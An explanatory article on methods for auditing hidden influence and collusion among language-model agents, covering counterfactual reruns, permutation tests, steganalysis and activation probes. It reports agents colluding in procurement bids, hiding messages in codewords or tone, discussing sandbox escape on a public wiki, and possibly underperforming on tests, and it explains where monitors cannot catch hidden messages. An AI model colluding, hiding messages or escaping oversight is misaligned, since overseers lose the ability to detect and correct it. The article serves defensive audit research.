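# Auditing causal influence between AI agents with counterfactual tests and activation probes

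## What hidden influence between agents is, and what an audit must show

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses again. Many companies now run such agents in groups, where each agent has its own task and can write to the others. Hidden influence is an effect of one agent on another's behaviour that a reader of their messages would not notice. It can add up to a norm, which here means a way of acting that many agents in a population follow without being instructed to. An audit of hidden influence tries to establish, usually after the fact, which agents changed the behaviour of which others. Such audits are already needed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*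 (2026) that, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared an unsanctioned message board.

### How agents reach one another, and what a log keeps

The most obvious channel is a message from a sender to a receiver. Agents also write to shared records such as files, task lists and code repositories, often with no indication of who will read them. Many also have a memory, made up of notes saved during one run that reappear in the model's input in a later run, so a sentence an agent reads on Monday can affect what it does on Friday.

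Some channels between agents carry no words, so a transcript would not contain the messages sent through them. Diffusion language models produce text by refining many words at once. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a trained adapter that lets agents of this kind pass useful information to each other through such a channel. When the researchers removed the hidden message or swapped in another, the receiver's output changed in the direction they had predicted.

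An agent's trace is the record of its run. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists among its contents the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and their outputs, its memory operations and its messages to other agents. Real logs often hold much less. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes logging standards, advises developers in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are optional too. The companion standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has fields for the agent's name, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens (word fragments) that went in and out, but none for what the model computed internally. With only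 the default fields, an auditor might learn that an agent read 3,100 tokens at 14:02 but not who or what wrote them.

A full trace records what happened in a run, but an auditor must still determine what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. Wang and colleagues distinguish these three questions. A log can record that an agent opened a document just before acting, even if the document made no difference. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being valid evidence for it.

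### Influence as a counterfactual

"Made a difference" has a fairly exact meaning. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) also gives Lewis's later version, which allows for chance and requires only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Auditors of language-model agents need the later version because most of these agents choose words partly at random and can act differently when given the same text twice.

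Applied to agents, the definition is this: a message influences its receiver if the receiver would have acted differently, or with a different probability, had the message been different and the rest of its situation the same. As a formula, the effect of message $m$ on action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(m), s) - P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(m'), s)$$

where $s$ is the rest of the receiver's situation and $m'$ is whatever takes the message's place. The "do" marks that an experimenter sets the message, as opposed to waiting for cases where it happens to occur.

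Suppose agent A leaves a note in a shared file saying that a certain check can be skipped, and agents B and C then skip it. An investigator restores B to the moment before it read the note and reruns it 20 times with the note in place and 20 times without. B skips the check in 12 of the reruns with the note (60%) and 3 of those without it (15%), an effect of 45 percentage points. C never read the note, but someone reading the log in chronological order would still see A's note followed by both agents skipping the check.

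With 20 reruns in each arm, a rough 95% interval for the 45-point effect runs from about 18 to 72 points, so the investigator can be fairly confident that the note mattered but quite unsure how much. The effect also describes B's general tendency and doesn't establish what caused the one skip in the original log. B sometimes skips the check without the note, so it may have skipped it that time anyway.

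The size of the effect also depends on $m'$. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) define a message intervention as replacing the message while keeping the receiver's context, model weights, prompt template and decoding procedure fixed. They compare the real message with no message, and with a message the same sender produced for a different problem. For A's note, the corresponding choices would be to delete it or to swap it for a note of similar length on another subject. Deletion measures the effect of finding this note rather than nothing. The swap comes closer to measuring the effect of what the note recommends. If B gets careless after reading any note from a colleague, the two comparisons will give different results.

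### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Sociologists faced this problem long before there were AI agents to audit. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A child called Ian might truthfully answer yes because his friend Joey inspires him. He might also answer yes because they became friends through a shared taste for jumping off bridges, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling down.

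For agents, four explanations cover most cases. One is copying, where B read A's note and acted on it. Another is a common cause. Agents in a group are often copies of one model with nearly the same prompt, so two copies, A and C, that face the same slow check and the same deadline may both skip it without any contact. Lewis's definition handles this case by holding the past fixed. If A had not favoured skipping, the prompt would still have been the same, because it came first. The definition therefore rules out arguing that a different prompt would have kept C from skipping.

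A shared environment is another common cause, but one that can change while the agents work. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Cam and Sam, in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly. Sam resists for some months and then gains weight too, which looks as if Cam had influenced Sam. A test server that breaks down one afternoon could produce the same pattern among agents. Agents can also influence each other by changing their environment. If A had switched the check off in a shared settings file, A would have caused C to skip it even though no message passed between them.

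The remaining explanation is selection. Agents already inclined to cut corners may be the ones that look for notes about cutting corners. Readers of A's note would then skip the check more often than non-readers even if the note had no effect. In Ogburn's example, two injured runners become friends because of their injuries, and both later gain weight because of those injuries.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone cannot in general separate selection from copying when the trait behind the selection is unobserved. Suppose similar individuals tend to form ties, and Ian and Joey are tied. Joey's past behaviour then gives information about Joey's hidden trait, which gives information about Ian's trait and so about what Ian will do next. Joey's past therefore predicts Ian's future even if Joey has no effect on Ian, and adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the association.

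How far this carries over to agents is partly open. The proof has an exception for cases where the recorded traits capture everything that drives either the ties or the behaviour, and an operator who has every agent's prompt and model version knows more about them than any sociologist knows about a group of friends. Operators can also intervene on one agent and see whether another's behaviour changes, an option that Shalizi and Thomas noted researchers usually lack. The reruns of B are such an experiment. They compare B with itself, so B's prior inclinations are the same in both arms.

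### Signalling without listening

Influence is also easy to confuse with informativeness. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced two terms to distinguish them. Positive signalling means that a message carries information about its sender's observations or actions, and positive listening means that the receiver behaves differently because of the message. Signalling can occur without listening, even though there would then seem to be no reason to signal.

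Lowe and colleagues found a case where it does not. They used reinforcement learning to train pairs of small neural networks on simple games in which each player's reward depended on both players' choices. The rewards changed at random every round, both players could see them, and each player could send the other a symbol without penalty before acting. The symbols came to predict their senders' next actions, which counts as communication by the field's usual standards. In the smallest games, the agents scored 0.20 on a measure of how much information a symbol gives about its sender's next action, compared with almost zero for random symbols.

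The researchers then changed the symbols to see how the receivers responded. In 89% of the smallest games, and in 99.9% of the largest, a different symbol had almost no effect on the receiver's choice. They measured this effect with the causal influence of communication (CIC), which tracks how much the receiver's distribution of actions depends on the message it gets. They also trained agents with the symbols scrambled before delivery, so that no agent could learn anything from them, and the senders' score stayed at 0.20. This happened because each network used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol, so the symbol carried information about the action as a by-product. With separate networks for the two jobs, the score in the smallest games fell to 0.03.

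Lowe and colleagues studied tiny networks playing artificial games, and did not claim that the failure is common. Their logical point still applies beyond those games, and Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) repeat it in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*: a receiver can ignore a message however informative it is. Zhang and Emu have since adapted both terms to language-model agents. In the example, A's note is good evidence about A whether or not anyone acts on it, and a monitor that searches messages for talk of skipping checks would flag it even if every other agent ignored A. The opposite case, in which a receiver responds strongly to a message that looks ordinary to a human reader, is more worrying for an auditor.

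### Occurrence, route and history

An audit may set out to answer any of three questions, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

The narrowest is whether influence occurred. The reruns settle this for B, within the margin given above.

An audit must also consider how the influence reached B. B may have taken the advice from the note itself, from a summary of the note in its memory, or from some change that A made to the files. The experimental design has to match the route. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that editing what an agent reads without changing its environment measures only the direct effect of the text. If the earlier event also changed the environment, measuring the total effect requires either a rerun that branches off before the event or one that changes the text and environment together.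 C never read the note, but A could still have influenced it through B or a settings file. An investigator would have to rule out those routes before calling C's skip independent.

The broadest question is whether the influence explains the history of a whole population. Suppose 500 agents end up skipping the check. If most of them were like C, A's note may have affected B and still explain very little of the overall result. Adding up pairwise effects does not solve this problem. In Ogburn's example, three friends, Alex, Andy and Ari, each respond to the other two. We can't determine what Alex would have done had Andy behaved differently until we specify what Ari does.

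Counterfactual tests can also miss real influence when there are backup causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The shot killed the victim, but the victim would have died without it. Similarly, once a norm is well established and dozens of agents have posted the same advice, deleting any one post may change nothing, even for an agent that picked up the habit from that post.

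### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the model itself can also examine its activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for some property, such as whether the agent intends to deceive. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Researchers set the weights using examples with known labels. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, stress that a probe picks up whatever differs between its two groups of training examples, which may not be the property the researchers had in mind.

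Someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that score above it, and recall is the share of real cases that do. AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when few false alarms are acceptable. Suppose that 5% of harmless agents score above every influenced agent and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 1% catches no influenced agents. When influence is rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 agents of which 20 were influenced, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms and at most 20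 correct ones.

### What counts as evidence

Researchers who audit agents disagree about what should count as evidence of influence. One view is that logs can show influence if receivers' actions depend statistically on the messages they read, and the dependence remains after adjusting for common causes and selection. A stricter view, stated in the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, is that someone must restore the receiver's state, change what it read and run it again. A third view is that the evidence can be found in activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) takes this approach to agents that secretly work together. It scores each agent's activations with a probe, combines the scores across the group and reports collusion when the total passes a threshold.

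## The case for testing messages and actions statistically

Suppose several companies each send an agent to bid for contracts on the same procurement platform. Some of the agents secretly agree on who will win each round, and prices rise even though each bid looks defensible on its own. Ghanem (2026) uses this example in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* to argue that auditors will often have to work from traces alone. The platform's operator can see the bids, the tool calls and their timing, but it can't restore a company's agent to an earlier moment or inspect its activations, because the agent belongs to that company.

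Outside investigators have already had to work from agents' posts without being able to rerun the agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by researchers that agents calling themselves OpenAI models had posted 18,000 messages to a German wiki over six weeks. Volunteers then looked for more sites. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this was unconfirmed. For most of the new sites, they couldn't tell who was running the agents.

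Trace tests also work on old logs, even if the model that produced them is no longer available. One analysis can cover a whole population of agents, whereas a rerun examines one receiver at a time. Tests on actions can also detect collusion that the messages don't reveal. *Colosseum* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which agents are supposed to cooperate. A coalition of GPT-4.1-Mini agents increased its advantage by 18.5% over the baseline, although a language model that judged the agents for collusion found very little. Agents running Kimi-K2 often discussed collusion but didn't act on it, so a monitor that read only messages would have wrongly flagged them and missed the GPT agents.

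### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is what an agent wrote in a run and $Y$ is the outcome for the group, such as which supplier won, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Suppose that over 100 runs an agent recommends each of two suppliers 50 times, and each supplier wins 50 times. If the recommended supplier wins in 80 of the runs, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. The agents that produced this dependence may never have repeated the recommendation.

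Lowe and colleagues calculated a version of this, which they called instantaneous coordination, for pairs of agents. They counted how often each message occurred together with each action by the other player, turned the counts into probabilities and applied the formula. Unlike their CIC measure, this needs no intervention on the messages, so an auditor can compute it from a log. However, a message may predict the other player's action only because both players saw the same situation.

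Estimates of mutual information from small samples also tend to be too high. With two possible messages, two possible outcomes and 20 runs, the estimate averages about 0.04 bits even when the messages and outcomes are unrelated. With ten of each and 100 runs, it averages more than half a bit. Agents' messages are far more varied, so Ghanem proposes training a neural network to estimate the dependence instead of counting. These estimates are biased too, and Ghanem would compare them with the same estimator's results on harmless runs.

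Even a well-estimated dependence doesn't imply that agents exchanged messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game in which their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and one agent's guess could affect another's only through this shared feedback. Riedl tested whether two agents' current guesses together predicted their next guesses in a way that neither guess did alone. About 32% of 600 groups showed a significant effect, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

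In one stricter check, Riedl removed the patterns that simple simulated players would produce if each followed the feedback independently. The effect then vanished overall (p = 0.95) and remained only in groups where agents were instructed to think about what the others might do (p = 0.025). An auditor's conclusion can depend heavily on what counts as ordinary behaviour.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test uses the data to estimate how often two agents would match if their choices were unrelated. Say two agents each choose between options X and Y in 20 runs, and their choices match in 16. If a coin flip decided whether they matched in each run, the probability of 16 or more matches would be about 0.6%. But two agents that both prefer X will match more than half the time, even if their choices are unrelated. The auditor therefore pairs one agent's choices with the other's in random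 order, counts the matches and repeats the shuffle thousands of times. Each agent still picks X as often as before, but the shuffle removes any link between their choices in the same run. If both agents picked X in 10 of the 20 runs, about 1.2% of shuffles will give 16 or more matches, so the observed result is still fairly strong evidence of some connection.

The connection could come from the task. Suppose ten of the runs used a prompt that makes X look better, and the other ten used a prompt that favours Y. In each set of ten, each agent picked the favoured option in all but one run, and that run was different for each agent. They therefore matched in eight runs per set, or 16 in total. The shuffle described above gives the same 1.2%, although the agents had no contact.

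Shuffling only among runs of the same task fixes this problem. Within a task, the shuffled choices match in eight runs if the two exceptions fall in different runs, and in all ten if they coincide. Every possible shuffle therefore gives at least 16 matches in total, so the p-value is 1 and the apparent evidence disappears. The test can still detect real coordination. If the agents had each picked X in five of the ten runs on each task and matched in eight, only about 1.4% of the within-task shuffles would have produced at least as many total matches.

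Shuffling within tasks controls only for common causes that someone recorded, so the effects of an unrecorded server fault would still look like coordination. The test also fails when agents follow a norm without exception. If both agents pick X in every run of a task, every shuffle is identical to the real data, whether or not one agent copied the other.

Ghanem's version shuffles the agents' identities relative to the outcome, assuming that the agents are interchangeable if they aren't colluding. That assumption is doubtful when the agents differ. A supplier with a better model or lower costs will win more often than it does in the shuffled data, even without colluding.

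Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tried a permutation test on the public logs of the German wiki. The test counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within a short time, then shuffled the agents' names and counted again. The first attempt gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination. Murtuza then noticed that the number of different-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs examined, 2,286,667, because the code had discarded all same-agent pairs before shuffling. Shuffling the names could only turn some of the remaining pairs into same-agent pairs and lower the count, so the real data would have had the highest count whatever the agents had done.

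In the corrected test, which covered agents with at least five edits, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6%) were by different agents. This result was also extreme (p about 0.001), but in the other direction. The shuffled data contained more such pairs than the real data because agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page.

Yet agents on the wiki did pass information to one another. Murtuza found vocabulary typical of relayed messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and references to numbered rounds, in 4,320 of 13,692 revisions. An earlier search for more generic words like "message" and "reply" had found 33. Long editing sessions dominated the timing statistic and hid the relaying. Murtuza also cautions that such a test has limited power with 606 agents that have similar numbers of edits. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against coordination, and it would have been misleading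 on its own.

Some pages also acted as a common cause, because almost every agent that visited the wiki edited the front page or a few similar pages. Edits by different agents therefore accumulated there whether or not the agents had been in contact. Including eight of these pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, and the share of pairs made by different agents to 95.2%. Murtuza left these pages out of the permutation test. Shuffling names only among edits to the same page would be closer to shuffling within tasks.

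### Divergence from innocent text, and Cachin's bound

An auditor who suspects hidden messages can also compare suspicious text with innocent text. The practice of concealing a message inside harmless-looking content is called steganography, and steganalysis is the attempt to detect it. If innocent text follows a distribution $P$ and message-bearing text a distribution $Q$, their relative entropy is

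$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin became the first to define the security of hidden messages in information-theoretic terms (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*).

Cachin's bound limits what any detector can achieve. If the relative entropy is $e$ bits, a test that never flags innocent text will miss message-bearing text with a probability of at least $2^{-e}$. This is because a test reduces each text to "pass" or "flag", which can't increase the relative entropy between the two distributions. Innocent text passes with probability 1, and message-bearing text passes with probability $\beta$, the miss rate, so the relative entropy between the test results is $\log_2(1/\beta)$. This can't exceed $e$, so $\beta$ must be at least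 $2^{-e}$.

At 0.01 bits of relative entropy per message, a detector that sees one message will miss it at least 99.3% of the time. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so 100 of them provide 1 bit, and the miss rate is still at least 50%. With 1,000 messages, the lower bound on the miss rate falls to about 0.1%, though a real detector may do much worse.

Allowing some false alarms helps only to a limited extent. Ghanem derives a related ceiling from standard results:

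$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon$ is the relative entropy in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. For the 100 messages above, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 60% of cases. If the auditor sees only a random quarter of the messages, the maximum drops to about 30%.

However, longer logs help the auditor. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, gives a square-root law for imperfect steganography. Someone who sends $n$ images must keep the total hidden content proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ to avoid near-certain detection, so sending a hundred times as many images allows only ten times as much hidden content.

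All of this assumes that the auditor knows what innocent text looks like. This is a serious problem for language models, because the auditor must already know which texts are innocent to collect a sample of them. Ordinary output also varies a lot between models. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detection methods and found that detectors have mostly been tested on film reviews, tweets and news, and that methods based on large language models are relatively underexplored. They also list steganographic methods that leave a model's output distribution unchanged. The relative entropy is then zero, so no test of the text alone can beat guessing.

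A divergence test also doesn't measure influence. It would not flag a plain-English note that recommends skipping a check, even if hundreds of agents followed it. And a message can be full of hidden content that no agent acts on, which would be signalling without listening.

### Timing, tool calls and false alarms

Ghanem's design adds timing and tool calls to the other evidence. The timing features describe how regularly an agent sends messages and how often it acts. The tool-call features describe the order of its calls and how varied their arguments are. Logs that leave out the text often still record timing. However, common causes easily affect timing, since two agents will look synchronised if the same scheduler starts them on the hour or if they wait for the same slow server.

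Running all five tests separately at a 1% false-alarm rate could produce false alarms in up to 5% of harmless cases. Ghanem would instead combine the features into a single score and choose a threshold using control runs, in which the agents are known not to collude. With 99 control runs, an auditor can set the threshold at the highest control score. A new harmless run is as likely as any control run to score highest among the 100, so it will exceed the threshold 1% of the time. Lowering the rate to 0.1% takes 999 control runs.

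This guarantee requires no theory of how agents behave, but it does require control runs that resemble the harmless runs under audit, with the same tasks, models and tools. The procurement platform's operator may have no such runs, because it can't be sure that last year's bidders were honest either. Undetected collusion among the controls would raise the threshold and make new collusion harder to catch. Norms pose a similar problem, because once a habit has spread through a population, agents that have it will turn up among the controls too.

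The right significance threshold also depends on the number of comparisons. A population of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair at the 1% level would flag about 5,000 of them even if no agent influenced another. Identifying which agent influenced which therefore requires a far stricter threshold, and far more data on each pair, than testing whether the population as a whole is coordinating.

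No one yet knows how well the combined detector would work. Ghanem labels the paper's numerical results as placeholders until someone runs the experiments. The closest earlier work is Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), which also works from traces alone and relies on mutual information. Ghanem objects that Tailor tested it in environments without tools and against a fixed family of hiding methods, whereas capable colluders would keep changing their method in response to the detector. Ghanem's planned experiments would include colluders that adapt this way. They would also use a probe that reads the agents' activations to measure how much an auditor loses by having only traces.

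### Comparing readers who can and cannot decode a message

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't need a sample of innocent text. Agents hide messages to achieve something, so a hidden message should help a reader who can decode it more than one who can't. The auditor gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a "Sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and compares how well they do on some task.

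For each reader, the usable information in a message $Z$ is the improvement it makes to the best score that reader can achieve:

$$I(Z) = U(\text{with } Z) - U(\text{without } Z)$$

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

$$\Delta(Z) = I_{\text{rec}}(Z) - I_{\text{sen}}(Z)$$

Suppose both readers answer 50% of questions correctly without the message. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the Sentinel 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the receiver's 40-point improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the benefit was unavailable to the Sentinel. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines an important decision, and statistical tests on the text are weakest in such cases.

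Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that wrote reasoning for their own later use, making each model both sender and receiver. In the simplest experiment, they scrambled a growing share of the words in the Sentinel's copy. When the Sentinel was the same model as the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0, with no words scrambled, to 1, with all of them scrambled. With a weaker Sentinel, the gap was sometimes negative because the weaker model had more to gain from reading the legible parts.

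They also trained models to reason in private codewords while tracking a series of coin flips. The gap was 0.92 when the receiver used four codewords and the Sentinel knew none of them, and close to zero when the same model played both parts. Training the Sentinel on two of the four codewords reduced the gap to 0.29. When the receiver used two codewords and the Sentinel knew neither, the Sentinel was also missing two words, but the gap was 0.70. The size of the code was evidently a poor guide to how much a Sentinel could work out. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap further.

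Another of their results matters more for hidden influence. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries. The training data always rejected applicants of one nationality and accepted those of another, and the model learned to convey the right decision through the tone of its summaries. The untrained Sentinel interpreted the tone just as well, with both models reaching about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. By their definition this isn't steganography, since any capable model can read it. But the tone still drove the decision, and a person skimming the summaries might not notice it. An audit based on the gap would miss this kind of influence, which could be common among agents that are copies of one model or closely related models. In a separate experiment with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as receiver, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller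 gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because they could partly decode a related model's writing.

The result also depends on the task the auditor chooses. In one experiment, the same scrambled reasoning produced a gap near zero when the task was to predict the answer to a problem, but a large gap when the task was to tell whether the writer had mentioned being evaluated. A receiver that suspects a test could deliberately do badly on it. The test would also miss effects that appear only much later. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several tasks and several Sentinels, which would make it harder for a receiver to hide its advantage.

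Their method also no longer relies on traces alone. The auditor must intercept a message and replay it to the receiver, with and without its contents, in a setting where the receiver's response can do no harm. A company could do this with its own agents, but the operator of the procurement platform would need the bidders' permission.

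## The case for changing a message and rerunning the receiver

An operator that runs its own agents can change a message that one agent read and run that agent again, as well as look for patterns in the logs. Advocates of this approach hold that even a strong statistical dependence between two agents counts as influence only if changing the message changes what the receiver does.

The main strength of this test is that it compares the receiver with itself, which rules out common causes even if no one recorded them. The auditor also doesn't need a sample of innocent messages or any understanding of the suspicious one. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, comparing two readers revealed nothing, but rewriting the summary in a neutral tone and rerunning the model would probably have exposed the tone's effect.

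In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reruns to find influence that would be hard to see in a log. Each receiver had its own evidence for answering a question, such as retrieved passages, and could also read another agent's draft answer. The researchers ran five models on five sets of questions, with the draft either visible or hidden. They counted a receiver as able to answer a question alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the draft. Of the 2,667 cases that met this standard, the receiver switched to a wrong answer in 297 (11.1%) when it saw the draft. The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and question set.

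In 77 of the 82 switches the researchers examined, the receiver had given the draft's wrong answer. A log would show only that an agent read a draft and agreed with it, which also happens when two agents make the same mistake independently.

### The procedure

The auditor first restores the receiver to its state just before it read the message. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) measured influence among small simulated agents. They held fixed each receiver's internal memory and what it could see, because earlier events might otherwise have affected both the sender's behaviour and the receiver's response. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to hold fixed everything in its input before the message, including notes from earlier runs.

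The message also has to arrive at the right time. In an experiment from *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, one agent knew which of ten codes to look up and another had the table of codes. The agent that gave the final answer was right every time when the two exchanged messages while still working. When they exchanged messages only once, just before that answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.8% when it received nothing. An auditor who inserted a message too late could wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

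The auditor then chooses a replacement for the message and runs the receiver many times with each version. Both versions need the same number of attempts, since a model that answers a question twice may change its answer without outside influence. Gong and colleagues checked for this on a set of database questions. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers when its second attempt included the other agent's message, and 2 when it didn't.

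The auditor then compares the receiver's actions in the two arms. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can read the probability of each action directly instead of counting outcomes. Comparing only the average frequency of an action may not be enough, because a group can choose an action half the time whether its members alternate or each stick to one choice. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played ten-round games, with each player choosing between two actions every round. Players switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, but only 18.9% of the time when each could send a sentence before acting. The average frequency of each action could hide much of this change.

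Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Suppose B had skipped the check in 15% of its reruns both with and without A's note. With 20 reruns in each arm, the 90% interval for the effect would run from about −19 to +19 percentage points, so the effect could still be large in either direction. An equivalence test can show that an effect is negligible. The auditor decides in advance on the largest effect to ignore, say 5 points, and calls the effect negligible only if the whole interval falls between −5 and +5 points. For B, this would take about 280 reruns in each arm.

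Two checks can catch mistakes in the setup. Zhang and Emu require that swapping a message for itself produce no effect. Running the test on a case where the message must matter also shows whether the test can detect influence. Even a sound setup can mislead if the environment has changed since the original run, or if several messages gave the same advice.

### Causal influence of communication

CIC summarises the effects of all the messages a sender might have sent. Jaques and colleagues developed the idea as a training method. They rewarded an agent when its choice changed the probabilities of another agent's next action, compared with the average over the choices it could have made. Lowe and colleagues independently proposed a version for measuring whether agents listen to each other's messages, and adopted the name from Jaques and colleagues. In a fixed situation $s$, it is

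$$\mathrm{CIC}(s) = \sum_m p(m \mid s) \sum_a p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(m), s)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(m), s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

where $p(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the sender sends message $m$, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the receiver's probability of action $a$ averaged over those messages.

Suppose a sender is equally likely to send either of two messages. The receiver acts with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. On average it acts half the time, so an observer who doesn't know the message has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the receiver will do. Knowing the message reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits. CIC is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If the receiver ignored the messages, CIC would be zero.

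CIC uses the formula for mutual information, but the probabilities come from setting the message by experiment while keeping the situation fixed. Lowe and colleagues illustrate why the situation matters with a game in which the sender truthfully announces its move and the receiver's best reply depends on payoffs that change at random every round. The receiver uses every message, but over many rounds the messages and replies are statistically independent, so the mutual information in the log is zero. CIC is high because it is calculated separately for each set of payoffs. Grouping the logged rounds by payoff would also reveal the influence, but only if the log included the payoffs.

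CIC depends on how often the sender sends each message. If the sender in the earlier example sent the first message 99% of the time, CIC would fall from 0.53 bits to about 0.025, even though the receiver would respond to both messages as before. Before weighting by frequency, the rare message would contribute about 2.4 bits. If a norm leads nearly every agent to give the same advice, CIC will be close to zero even if the advice still influences every agent that reads it. An auditor should therefore report the effect of each message as well as the average.

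Averaging over time can hide influence too. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to send symbols, influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, because receivers responded only when a symbol was useful to them. Most messages between language-model agents may likewise change nothing. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends CIC to cover all of a sender's earlier messages at once, by comparing how uncertain the receiver's next action is with and without them. This can capture influence that builds up over several messages.

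Agents can influence each other through visible actions as well as messages. In one game that Jaques and colleagues studied, agents collected apples, and one agent moved only when it was heading for an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple changed its plans when it saw that agent move. An audit that replaced only messages would have missed this influence, so an auditor may need to replace visible actions too.

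### What each replacement isolates

Lowe and colleagues warn that deleting a message can give a misleading result, because neural networks are sensitive to unusual inputs. A receiver that normally gets a message may fail without one, even if the deleted message contained nothing useful.

A message from another case avoids this problem by keeping the usual format, but it isn't neutral because the receiver may act on the wrong content. In another experiment in *Hidden Messages*, two agents each had one of the facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the correct one and 46.8% with one from a different question. Accuracy was 34 points higher with the correct message than with the wrong one, but only about 8 of those points were a gain over no message.

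Editing the message gives a more specific comparison. Gong and colleagues reversed the conclusion of the other agent's draft while keeping its citations and step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of model and question set, replacing a right conclusion with a wrong one lowered the receiver's accuracy, and the opposite change raised it. They then changed only the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion. This had a significant effect in four of nine combinations, so a conclusion can sometimes change the receiver's answer even when the accompanying reasoning supports a different one.

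An auditor can also have the receiver write the replacement message itself, using the same amount of computation. If the receiver does just as well with its own message, the original may have helped only by giving it more material to work from, and the sender may have contributed nothing the receiver couldn't have produced alone.

Finally, the auditor can keep the text and change its stated author. Lorè and colleagues replayed saved decisions with the partner's message presented as the player's own, and vice versa. They also inserted unrelated text with and without the formatting that marked it as the partner's. Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of attribution, while comparing the version in the partner's format with a real message in the same format isolates the effect of content.

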